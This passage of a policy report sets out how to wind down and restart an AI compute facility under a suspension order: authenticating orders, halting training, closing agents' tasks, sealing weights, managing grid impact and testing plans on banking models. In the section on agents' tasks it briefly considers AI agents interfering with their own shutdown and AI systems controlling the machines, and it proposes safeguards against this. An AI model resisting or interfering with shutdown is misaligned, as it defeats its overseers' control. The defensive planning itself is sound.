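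| Save and stop training | Developer | The saved copy loads correctly |
| Close AI agents' tasks | Developer and customers | A list with an outcome for each task |
| Drain user requests | Developer | No requests in progress |
| Isolate networks | Operator, with an inspector | Test connections fail in both directions |
| Seal the model weights | Developer and regulator | Matching checksums in the custody log |
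| Reduce power | Operator, with the grid operator | Meter readings for each hall |
| Confirm to the regulator | Person in charge | Signed report and an inspector's visit |

A forged shutdown order would be an easy way to attack everyone who uses the site. The duty manager should therefore ignore the contact details in the message, call the regulator on a number already on file, and ask two officials to read out codes from a sealed list. The codes should be on paper so that they still work if intruders have taken over the site's email.

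During this check, the operator can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as refusing new jobs and pausing training. Pausing training for a false alarm would cost relatively little. If half of the developer's 60,000 chips are training a model, a half-hour pause costs about $30,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

The person in charge needs authority over the operator's, the developer's and the cloud provider's staff, and contracts should grant it in advance. Every shift needs someone who can take the role, because an order could arrive at any hour.

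Saving a training run is quick. With storage that accepts 200 gigabytes a second, saving the two-trillion-parameter model's 28 terabytes of weights and training state would take 140 seconds. Developers also save regularly because machines fail. If the last save is half an hour old, skipping the final one wastes another $30,000 or so of computing, so officials in a real emergency have little reason to wait for it. The developer should keep the previous copy until an engineer has loaded the new one, since an interrupted save may be useless.

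Draining means the developer stops sending new requests to the site and lets the machines finish the answers they have started. New requests should get a clear message that the service has stopped, because otherwise customers' software may keep retrying instead of switching to its fallback. If the order allows the model to run elsewhere, the developer can redirect requests, but other sites may not have room. A developer that runs four equal sites at 80% of capacity and closes one would need 107% of the remaining three sites' capacity. It should decide beforehand which customers to turn away.

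The operator disconnects the developer's machines and storage from the outside before sealing begins, so that nobody can send the weights out while engineers prepare the archive. It leaves open the retained hall's own connection, any supervised lines for customers' data, and the links that control power and cooling.

The power meter at the site's grid connection is too coarse to prove that every machine has stopped. At 2 kilowatts a chip, one copy of a model running on 64 chips would draw about 0.13 megawatts, less than 1% of the 20 megawatts that the suspended site still uses. A separate meter on each closed hall would reveal this load, since the hall's reading should be close to zero.

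### AI agents' unfinished tasks

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using other software, such as email, databases or payment systems. Suppose an agent stops after paying 600 of 1,000 employees. The other 400 won't get paid unless someone restarts the task, but restarting it from the beginning would pay the first 600 twice.

The developer should stop agents from taking new tasks, then let each one run to its next safe stopping point, where no action is half done. For the payroll agent, that is the end of a payment. The software that runs each agent then records what the agent has finished, what remains and who should take over. Each payment should carry a unique number so that the bank can reject a repeat. After a set time, such as an hour, the developer stops any agents still running.

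People then have to check the doubtful cases. If customers had 50,000 tasks in progress and 2% involved something hard to undo, there would be 1,000 to check. At five minutes each, 20 people would need a little over four hours. Customers know best what their tasks were for, so each should get a list of its doubtful tasks the same day.

Agents may also hold passwords to outside systems or have started programs on other companies' computers. Those programs will keep running after the facility stops. The developer needs a register of both the passwords and the programs so that it can cancel the passwords and ask the other companies to stop the programs.

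Some agents are harder to find because the program directing them runs on a customer's own computer and only sends requests to the model at the facility. When the model stops responding, that program might automatically switch to another company's model and continue a half-finished task. The notice to customers should state whether they need to stop such programs themselves.

If the agents are the danger, the operator first cuts their network access and cancels their passwords, without giving them time to finish. Staff can use logs that the agents can't change to deal with the unfinished work later. Agents shouldn't manage their own shutdown in any case, since they might interfere with it. Ordinary software can enforce the time limit instead.

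### What a sudden stop does to the grid

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at each moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators speed up, and the frequency of the current rises above its normal level, 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. If the frequency climbs too far, power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which can lead to a blackout.

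The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, investigated one such loss, which occurred on 10 July 2024. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line at about 7 p.m., and automatic equipment tried repeatedly to reconnect the line. This caused six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Some data centers count such drops and typically switch to backup power after three in a minute, then stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand.

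About 1,500 megawatts of data center load dropped off the grid, and about 1,260 megawatts did not return for hours. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to bring it down.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure took a line out of service in Northern Virginia. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, published in PJM Inside Lines by the region's grid operator, reports that 2,970 megawatts of data centers switched to backup power. The resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand across PJM's region fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes and reported no significant effects on reliability. It says the 2024 event and a similar one in February 2025 occurred in the same utility's area.

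The grid lost these data centers' demand just as it would in an abrupt suspension, although nobody had ordered them to stop and their computers could keep running on backup power. If losing 1,500 megawatts of demand raised the frequency by 0.047 hertz, losing the example facility's 180 megawatts would raise it by roughly 0.006 hertz, which is too little to endanger a grid of that size. Voltage near the site is a more realistic concern, and a small or isolated grid would be less able to absorb the loss.

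A suspension order covering many sites could be dangerous even on a large grid. If 20 sites like the example facility each dropped 180 megawatts in the same minute, the grid would lose 3,600 megawatts of demand, almost as much as in July 2026. A regulator suspending several sites should therefore agree on a staggered shutdown schedule with the grid operators.

### What NERC has advised and proposed

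So far NERC has mostly given advice. In a 2025 alert, it recommended that transmission line owners set clear performance criteria for large power users. A stronger alert followed on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, including finding out how fast each data center's demand can rise or fall and setting up direct communication with the site. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but face no penalty for failing to take the actions.

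NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline, also recommends that data centers themselves warn grid operators of planned step changes in demand and have a contact available day and night. A data center operator could put both measures in its wind-down plan now.

NERC has proposed standards for data centers, which will become mandatory in the United States only if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. In July, FERC (2026) ordered NERC to file its first standards for data centers by the end of the year. The August drafts would require site owners to comply with grid operators' instructions (Meier, *NERC Computational Load Update*, 2026) and would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Utility Dive, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, October 2026).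 NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (POWER Magazine, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

These first standards won't require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. NERC expects to address this in 2027, but PJM has asked FERC to approve its own requirement from 16 January. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* says existing sites would have at least a year to comply, and PJM still has to develop limits on how fast demand may change.

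A suspension order could conflict with the proposed duty to obey grid operators. For example, a minister might demand an immediate stop while the grid operator asks for ten more minutes. The order should state which instruction prevails. Often the facility's operator could satisfy both by stopping the dangerous model at once and running meaningless calculations on the chips to keep power use up for a few minutes. Keeping the chips running would be unsafe if intruders or an AI system controlled the machines.

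### From 200 megawatts to 20

California's grid operator, CAISO, has proposed limiting changes in a large site's demand to 20 megawatts a minute, including during startup and shutdown. Its *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026) lists the same limit for Texas's grid operator and the utility Southern Company, and 10 megawatts a minute for Alberta's grid operator. The example facility has to cut its demand by 180 megawatts, which takes nine minutes at 20 megawatts a minute and 18 minutes at 10.

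The Californian limit of 20 megawatts a minute is an average over ten minutes. On a plain reading, the example facility could drop all 180 megawatts in one second and still comply, because the average would be 18 megawatts a minute. CAISO says it may set separate limits for faster changes. In the meantime, a wind-down plan should apply the limit to every minute.

Suppose the operator has to make the whole reduction in one evening. It turns off 98,000 chips in four stages, along with the cooling they no longer need.

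| What stops | Chips | Reduction (MW) | Site's power afterwards (MW) | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training by the developer | 30,000 | 55 | 145 | 2.75 |
| Climate research and tax letters | 8,000 | 15 | 130 | 0.75 |
| Commercial customers | 30,000 | 55 | 75 | 2.75 |
| The developer's model for users | 30,000 | 55 | 20 | 2.75 |

Training shuts down first because no outside user is waiting for it, and the developer's model shuts down last to leave time for requests in progress to finish. If that model is the reason for the shutdown order, its chips shut down first instead. The person in charge calls the grid operator before the first stage so that the operator can reduce power station output as the facility's demand falls. Ten-minute pauses between stages would let the facility and the grid operator check their readings, and would bring the total shutdown time to 39 minutes.

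In an emergency, the operator could skip the pauses or cut everything at once. For one site on a large grid, the frequency figures suggest that officials needn't accept even a nine-minute delay if lives are at risk, unless the grid operator knows of a local voltage problem.

### Backup generators and cooling

Cutting off a data center's electricity doesn't necessarily stop its computers. Batteries take over at once and keep the machines running while generators, usually diesel, start up. The Brown University white paper found that American officials lack a quick and lawful way to cut a site's power. Even if they had one, the machines might keep computing until the generators ran out of fuel.

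The operator has to disconnect the batteries and generators from each closing hall before it cuts the hall's grid supply. It should leave them connected to the retained hall, customers' storage, cooling and alarms. An inspector can check the switches on the day of the shutdown and the fuel gauges a week later.

Pumps and fans should keep running for a while after the machines in each hall shut down, because the chips could overheat within minutes if cooling stopped while they were still working. Once most of the machines are off, large chillers may not run steadily at a tenth of their normal load, in which case the site needs a smaller unit for the equipment left on. In a long suspension, technicians also have to drain or treat the liquid in idle cooling pipes to prevent corrosion.

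### Three timetables

The same steps take very different amounts of time depending on the notice. The times below are suggestions for the example facility.

| | Emergency: 6 hours | Short notice: 3 weeks | Scheduled: 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the order | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 day |
| Notify customers | Within 30 minutes | Day 1 | Week 1 |
| Refuse new jobs | At once | Day 1 | Month 5 |
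| Stop training | Within 5 minutes, using the last saved copy if necessary | Day 2, after a fresh save | Month 6 |
| Close agents' tasks | At once; people check them afterwards | 1 day | Last two weeks |
| Copy customers' data | Too late for most | From day 1 | Months 2 to 5 |
| Seal the weights | Isolate at once, seal within 6 hours | First week | Last month |
| Turn off chips | Within 1 hour | Developer's on day 2, most others on day 20 | Hall by hall in the last week |
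| Main sacrifice | Unfinished work, and data with no copy elsewhere | Time to test replacement services | Months of continued risk |

In an emergency the computing stops first, and customers recover from copies they had already stored elsewhere. Keeping those copies current is easier than making them, because customers change only 4 petabytes of data each day. Sending that much takes a little over two hours at full speed, or about 9% of the lines' daily capacity. A customer that copies its data every night would lose at most a day's work. The main cost is renting storage at a second site.

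Three weeks is enough to move most data, but it leaves customers little time to test whether their software works properly at the new provider. Customers with the most data may still be copying it when the chips shut down, and would need the supervised export period to finish.

Six months' notice gives customers ample time to move, but it is risky for everyone else if the site really is insecure. Some developers might use the time to rush through one last training run or copy their model to a country with looser rules. A long notice period should therefore come with interim limits, such as a ban on starting larger training runs. Critical public services should move first, even when there seems to be plenty of time, because an emergency could interrupt the schedule early on.

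### Restarting in stages

Before the site restarts, the operator has to show that it has fixed the cause of the suspension, much as the British "last-resort" amendment would require. A regulator could go further and state in the original order what evidence it will accept. After a break-in, for example, outside testers could try the intruders' route again. If one model caused the suspension, it can stay sealed while the rest of the site reopens.

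The regulator also needs a deadline for its answer, because each day of waiting costs the operator about $4.8 million in revenue at full use, while an official who delays has much less to lose.

Equipment that has stood idle for months needs inspection because batteries run down, diesel goes stale, and pumps and cooling pipes can leak. After a break-in, technicians must also reinstall software from clean copies and check the firmware, where an intruder could hide. They should then test every server with a calculation whose answer is known, because a damaged chip can keep running while producing wrong results. If 1% of the site's 12,500 servers failed, 1,000 chips would be out of use.

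Power has to return gradually. NERC found no significant problems when the data centers reconnected in 2024, but warned that an uncontrolled return could cause them. Its guideline recommends that grid companies avoid reconnecting large blocks of demand at once. According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, a Texas rule change, NOGRR282, also covers the return to normal operation, to keep consumption from rising too quickly.

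At 20 megawatts a minute, the example facility could return to full power in nine minutes, but inspections will make the restart much slower. The operator could start one hall for tests, bring back commercial customers over the next week, and then restart the developer's chips. Critical public services that moved elsewhere should return last, perhaps after a month of steady running, because faults are most likely in the first days.

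Agents shouldn't resume old tasks automatically. An agent that picked up a 90-day-old instruction might order supplies that a hospital had already bought elsewhere. Customers should approve each task again or cancel it.

Customers also need the right not to return. Some will have signed yearlong contracts with other providers, and some won't trust the site again. No known law gives customers this right specifically after a suspension, although the EU's Data Act lets many of them switch providers anyway. A wind-down plan could let any customer leave without a penalty once a suspension has lasted 30 days. The operator would then ask each customer whether it wanted to return. If a customer didn't reply, the operator would not bill it, but would not treat its silence as permission to delete its data.

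### When a suspension becomes a closure

A site can pass every inspection and still have too few customers to reopen. At the prices in the 90-day budget, the example facility would spend about $63 million a month at full power on rent, interest, electricity, staff, guards and networks, excluding loan principal. Renting out all its chips would bring in $144 million a month, so it would need to rent out about 44% of them to cover those costs.

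The frontier developer normally rents 60% of the site's chips. If it left for good and every other customer returned, the site would earn $57.6 million a month and lose money. The developer is unlikely to wait for the site to reopen, because a company racing to train its next model needs chips within weeks and may have to commit to another provider for years. The site's chips also become less competitive as they age. If their rental price fell from $2 to $1.60 an hour during a long suspension, the site would have to rent out 55% of them to break even.

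The site may stop being commercially viable long before the operator or the government admits it. The operator has reason to keep promising a restart, because lenders and remaining customers might otherwise leave. A government might prefer to keep extending a temporary order if permanent closure required stronger evidence or compensation.

A law could require the regulator to review a suspension every 30 days and a court to approve any extension beyond 90 days. At each review, the operator would disclose how many customers intended to return and how long its money would last. If a restart no longer looked realistic, the regulator would declare the site closed. Customers could then stop paying to keep a place there, and the operator would have to set a final date for them to collect their data before lenders removed the machines.

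## Judging and testing the plan

A reviewer has to find out whether the operator could carry out each step of a wind-down, because any step can look convincing on paper. No known law requires anyone to test a compute operator's wind-down plan. The tests, scores and penalties described below for operators are proposals that borrow from existing and proposed bank rules.

### A written plan and a usable one

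A reviewer can learn a lot by asking the operator to produce something the plan says it has, and timing how long it takes. American banks must give regulators a list of key employees, because officials need to know whom to call when a bank fails. Hill (2025), in *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, argued that the filed list matters less than the bank's ability to produce an accurate one at the time of failure. Similarly, a night manager who can print the customer list at 3 a.m. and reach customers at the numbers on it is much stronger evidence than a statement in the plan that the operator "maintains contact details for all customers".

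Under the FDIC's current rule, a plan can fail if "observable and verifiable capabilities" don't support it. But in April 2025, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, the agency said it would look mainly at the quality and thoroughness of plans instead of comprehensively verifying what banks could do. It added that a plan that answered every question was unlikely to draw a serious finding. Reviewers who judge plans that way will get complete plans, but the plans may not be usable.

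Critics of living wills say the plans became paperwork. Jonathan Gould, the banking regulator who doubts the FDIC's authority to demand them, used to draft such plans for banks. *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026) describes them as products of a compliance exercise rather than "an accessible reference" for people dealing with a failing company. Neither Credit Suisse nor Silicon Valley Bank followed its plan when it got into trouble. Gould also cited an estimate by Michael Ohlrogge, a law professor, that resolving failed banks has cost at least $45 billion more than it should have over fifteen years, and worried that planning had contributed. The estimate is weak evidence against plans, because Ohlrogge says costs began to rise with the financial crisis, several years before banks filed their first plans.

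The complaint about unreadable documents is much stronger, and it is a good reason to test plans. A regulator could limit the emergency part of a wind-down plan to ten pages and give no credit for the rest of the text. Tests can also become a formality if the operator moves the same easy workload every year, so the inspector should choose what to test.

### The FDIC's data-room test

The FDIC has proposed a test of one narrow ability, setting up a "virtual data room", the secure online store where it puts a failed bank's records for potential buyers to inspect before bidding. Potential buyers told the agency that they need complete, well-organized and timely information. If they don't get it, they bid less to allow for what they can't see, and the Deposit Insurance Fund bears the cost. Hill voted against the current rule, but in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule* (2024)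 he still counted the ability to set up a data room quickly among the lessons of the 2023 failures.

The test would be voluntary. A bank that signed up would get at least four weeks' warning, and would then have 48 hours to fill the data room with everything on a specified list. The list includes:

- general ledgers and other financial records
- data on loans, securities and investments
- an organizational chart and the names of key staff
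- important contracts with outside companies
- recent internal reports on risk

A bank that left out anything would fail, because the FDIC would give no partial credit. Banks would repeat the test every three years.

The reward for passing is a cut of 0.5 basis points (0.005%) in the bank's insurance fee, which the FDIC charges on roughly the bank's assets minus its equity. If that base were $200 billion, the bank would save $10 million a year, or $30 million before the next test. The first discounts would start only after every bank in the initial group had taken the test, which could take a year.

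A bank could earn a further discount of 0.5 basis points by giving the FDIC temporary access to its data and systems, including its main records of deposits and loans. The FDIC would use the access to build tools for receiving that data if the bank failed suddenly. S&P Global quotes Hill as saying that the FDIC could then "quickly plug into the relevant systems". The first round of visits would take about four years, with follow-ups every seven years. The discount would start soon after a bank signed up, and a bank that later refused access would have to repay it.

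Four weeks' warning is generous. Silicon Valley Bank failed too quickly for the FDIC to look for buyers, and a bank with a month to prepare could assemble by hand information it couldn't have produced on the night it failed. The test would still reveal missing records. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the FDIC also announced data-room exercises for 2026 under its existing rule, at banks that filed full plans in 2025 or 2026.

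### Five tests for a compute facility

Suppose the example facility has 400 customers. The closest equivalent of the data-room test is to give the operator 48 hours to produce the customer inventory, showing each customer's chips, critical public services, longest tolerable interruptions and outside dependencies. An inspector compares it with the site's meters and bills, and with a separate list from health and emergency authorities. To pass, the inventory must account for 99% of the chips in use and every critical service. Critical services need the stricter mark because an inventory could cover 99% of the chips and still omit the ambulance service, which uses fewer than half of the remaining 1,000.

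The inspector also watches the operator contact all 400 customers, starting outside office hours. The operator passes if every critical service answers within 30 minutes and 98% of the other customers reply within a day. This test needs repeating often. If 2% of the contacts go out of date each month, about 6% will be useless after three months, 22% after a year, and more than half after the three years the FDIC would allow between tests.

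Next, the operator and a customer move a copy of a workload the inspector has picked, while the original keeps running. If the inspector picks the service that sorts hospital scans, the copy has to be running on the receiving provider's reserved chips within a day. Staff then give the copy 1,000 scans that doctors have already read. The copy passes if it flags every urgent case that the original flagged. Renting 1,100 chips for two days at $2 an hour each would cost about $106,000.

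To test the sealing of model weights without exposing them, the developer seals a harmless 4-terabyte file in the same way. The inspector names three of the five key holders, who have 24 hours to open the archive on an offline computer and match its checksum. There are ten possible groups of three, and if the arrangement works only for the three holders who live nearby, it gives much less protection against a lost key than it appears to.

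The test of retained capacity is the riskiest. Engineers disconnect the retained hall from the rest of the site and run the ambulance, scan and benefits services there for 24 hours, including a busy evening. The operator passes if no service is down for longer than its limit and the hall and its shared equipment stay within 6 megawatts. The ambulance service can be down for only ten minutes, so its duplicate must be ready, and engineers should reconnect the hall if calls are still failing after five minutes. It makes sense to try the benefits service alone first.

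The operator could have four weeks' notice of the workload and retained-capacity tests, since a surprise test might harm patients. After the first round, the inventory and contact tests should come without warning. The operator should repeat the contact test every three months, while a yearly cycle would suit the others.

### Keeping the plan away from attackers

The customer inventory would be very useful to an attacker because it shows which services people can least do without, how soon an outage would hurt them and what each service depends on. If a regulator collects this information, attackers have another place to steal it from. In June, Gould recalled a breach of bank data at the agency he now heads, and said that a regulator should be clear about how it uses and protects what it collects (*Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the FDIC's fee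 proposal doesn't discuss the security risks of the data-room test or of access to banks' systems.

An operator can reduce the danger by splitting up the plan. The system map could identify customers only by code numbers, with their names in a separate file. Inspectors could read the map at the operator's office and take away only their scores. The regulator could keep a short emergency contact sheet offline. No part of the plan needs to contain passwords. Customers should see whether the site passed, but the public doesn't need to know which hall houses an ambulance service's systems.

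Some risk would remain, but officials would otherwise have to search for the same information during an emergency, when intruders may already be inside the site and know it better than the officials do.

### A scoring sheet for two plans

The sheet below compares two invented plans for the example facility. The weak plan has 600 pages and discusses four failure scenarios in detail. The strong plan has 45 pages and a set of tables.

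| What the reviewer scores | Points | Weak plan | Strong plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: customer inventory | 15 | 5: took five days and missed the benefits service | 15: took 31 hours |
| Test: customer contacts | 10 | 4: 290 of 400 replied | 10: 394 replied, including all critical services |
| Test: moving a workload | 15 | 6: installed, but couldn't start without a license server at the old site | 15: ran correctly within 19 hours |
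| Test: opening a sealed archive | 10 | 0: the only key holder was on vacation | 10: opened in 9 hours |
| Test: retained capacity | 15 | 0: scan sorting failed when engineers disconnected the hall | 15: all three services ran for 24 hours |
| Replacement chips | 10 | 2: a promise of "reasonable efforts" | 7: reserved for critical services, but few for other customers |
| Copies of data elsewhere | 10 | 0: backups are in the next hall | 8: nightly copies for critical services and most other customers |
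| Wind-down money | 5 | 5: trust and bond in place | 5: trust and bond in place |
| Shutdown drill | 5 | 3: right order, but an hour late | 4: on time, with one missed call to the grid operator |
| Faults fixed since the last test | 5 | 0: none of nine | 3: five of eight |
| Total | 100 | 25 | 92 |

A plan would have to pass all five tests and score at least 75 points to be acceptable. If only the score counted, an operator could score zero on retained capacity, leave hospitals without their scan service, and still get 85 points. Unlike the FDIC's test, the score sheet gives partial credit, so that the regulator can see how far a failing operator is from passing. The exact weights are a matter of judgment, but most of the points should depend on things an inspector has watched.

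A regulator that only read the two plans might well prefer the weak one, which is longer and covers more scenarios. Its statements about the backups are true, but it leaves out that a suspension would also close the next hall.

### Signs that a plan would fail

A reviewer can find some serious faults before any test begins:

- **Nobody has called the contacts.** The list has general switchboard numbers, or names people who left last year.
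- **Several operators are counting on the same spare chips.** A provider with 5,000 idle chips might promise 2,000 to each of six operators. It could keep any two of those promises, but a flaw in software they all use could close all six sites at once.
- **One person controls the keys.** Splitting a key among five employees doesn't help much if they all report to the same manager or keep their shares in the same password program.
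- **The copies are inside the facility that would be suspended.** This applies to customers' backups and encryption keys, and to the wind-down plan itself.
- **The operator has never failed a test.** It may be very good, but more likely the tests were too easy.

An operator sees only its own contracts, so it can't tell whether other operators' plans rely on the same spare chips. The regulator can add up what each provider has promised across all the plans, and should do so whenever it receives a new plan.

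### Who should judge the plan

The regulator can compare operators and order changes, but it may be slow. According to Gould, American regulators took from October 2013 to August 2014 to comment on the first group of banks' 2013 plans, and had to clarify those comments in February 2015. When they rejected plans in April 2016, they relied partly on expectations they had never published. First Republic and Silicon Valley Bank both filed plans a few months before they failed in 2023, and the FDIC had not finished reviewing First Republic's, according to the FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions* (2024). The FDIC's inspector general later blamed weaknesses in the agency's planning partly on a shortage of staff to review the plans.

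A compute regulator would probably have even fewer people who understand the machines. It should publish its pass marks before operators write their plans. It should also have deadlines for its own work, such as 30 days to check the inventory and contacts and six months to complete the tests.

An independent assessor could supply the missing engineers. But an assessor whom the operator chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and one who also sells advice on plans has a reason to make them complicated. Gould, who checked financial models for banks' plans, found that the models relied heavily on assumptions and were less rigorous than other financial models. Gould also described an industry of consultants, lawyers and whole departments whose work depends on the plans continuing. The regulator could choose the assessor, bill the operator, and change assessors every few years.

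The operator's board of directors is the least independent of the three and usually has the least technical knowledge. But it controls the budget, and no outsider can make engineers available for a drill if the directors won't pay for it. Directors should sign the test results and a dated list of repairs, since their signature on a 600-page plan is weak evidence that they have read it.

The regulator would therefore choose the tests, the assessor would run them, and the regulator would decide whether the operator had passed. The board would be responsible for fixing any faults.

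### Penalties, rewards and small operators

The FDIC's proposals would replace penalties for insured banks with a reward, the discount. Cleary Gottlieb explains that a bank can currently face enforcement action for violating any part of the planning rule, and that the proposal would remove both that provision and the "not credible" finding. According to KPMG's *Resolution Submissions* (2026), the FDIC justifies the discount by saying that banks that take part should cost less when they fail.

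A reward encourages a bank to show what it can do instead of hiding problems, as it might under threat. But the worst-prepared companies, which a regulator most needs to test, can stay out of a voluntary scheme. Gould called the discount "creative" but said the FDIC should adjust its requirements so that banks find it worthwhile to develop and maintain these abilities.

A regulator couldn't offer the same discount to compute facilities, which pay no insurance fee. It could reward them with a smaller wind-down bond instead. At 2% a year, halving a $31 million bond would save the operator $310,000 a year, about 0.02% of the example facility's annual revenue at full use. Refusing permission to add 10,000 chips would cost the operator $14.4 million a month in revenue, so the regulator would have to rely mainly on penalties.

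Penalties should apply when an operator fails to make repairs. An operator that fails a test could have 90 days to fix the fault and try again, which is as long as American regulators usually give a bank to revise a deficient plan. If it failed again, the regulator would block it from adding new chips until it passed. The regulator should fine an operator for false records on the first offence. It should not penalize an operator for a fault that the operator finds and reports itself, or the operator will stop looking for faults.

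Small operators can fairly complain that testing takes a larger share of their revenue. If a year's tests and repairs cost $1 million, the example facility would spend about 0.06% of its revenue on them. A 5-megawatt site with 2,500 chips at the same price would spend 2.3%, which might push it to sell to a larger rival. The FDIC's discount also favors larger banks. By passing the data-room test, a bank with a $30 billion fee base would save $1.5 million a year, and one with a $1 trillion fee base would save $50 million. The larger bank's savings would be 33 times as great, but its cost of filling the data room is unlikely to be.

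Large companies can also argue that they have already done the required work. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, wants the data-room capabilities its members developed for their section 165(d) plans to count as a full pass. This would avoid duplicate work, but the regulator should accept an earlier result only if it is recent and covers the same records.

One way to limit the cost is to exempt facilities below a certain size. The FDIC would raise its own threshold for banks from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 48 to 32. But a compute facility's size is a poor guide to what it hosts. A small site with no critical services could do only the inventory and contact tests, which need little equipment. One that hosted an ambulance service would have to show that the service could survive a suspension,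 perhaps with a shared team of testers and some public funding. Without such help, the operator might refuse public customers.

### Critical services as a reason never to suspend

The operator could use its list of critical services to argue that no minister should ever suspend the site, and a more thorough list would make that argument sound more alarming.

To prevent this, the regulator could require a tested substitute for each critical service. If a service had none, the operator and the customer would have six months to arrange one, or the service would have to move to another site. An unprotected hospital would then count as a fault in the plan for the operator to correct, rather than as an argument against suspending the site. Until the operator corrected it, though, the hospital would still be some reason not to suspend the site.

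A tested plan also makes the threat of suspension more believable. Suppose officials expect $400 million of harm from leaving a security flaw open for three months, and $600 million from an unprepared suspension. The operator can work out that they probably won't act, and so has less reason to hurry with repairs. If the plan cuts the harm from a suspension to $150 million, suspending the facility would do less harm than leaving the flaw open. The operator, knowing this, may fix the flaw without an order.

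Evidence from banking partly supports this. The New York Fed study found higher funding costs at banks with living wills, which suggests that investors thought the authorities had become more willing to let a large bank fail.

The government rescues of 2023 showed that the authorities were less willing than that. Gould quotes the Swiss finance minister of the time as saying that winding up Credit Suisse under its plan would have been legal, but that "the economic damage would be considerable". Years of planning had not convinced the Swiss government that the damage would be tolerable.

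A compute regulator can test parts of a suspension in advance, which a bank regulator can't do with a bank failure. Engineers can disconnect one hall for a day and then reconnect it. A minister who knows that the ambulance service kept running during such a test has better evidence than the Swiss government had. A test of one hall can't show what would happen if five sites closed together, so a threat to suspend all five would still be less believable.

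Making suspensions less harmful could also tempt a government to order one for a weak reason. The plan offers no protection against that, because it reduces the harm from unjustified orders as much as from justified ones. Protection would have to come from the legal threshold for an order and a court's power to overturn it.
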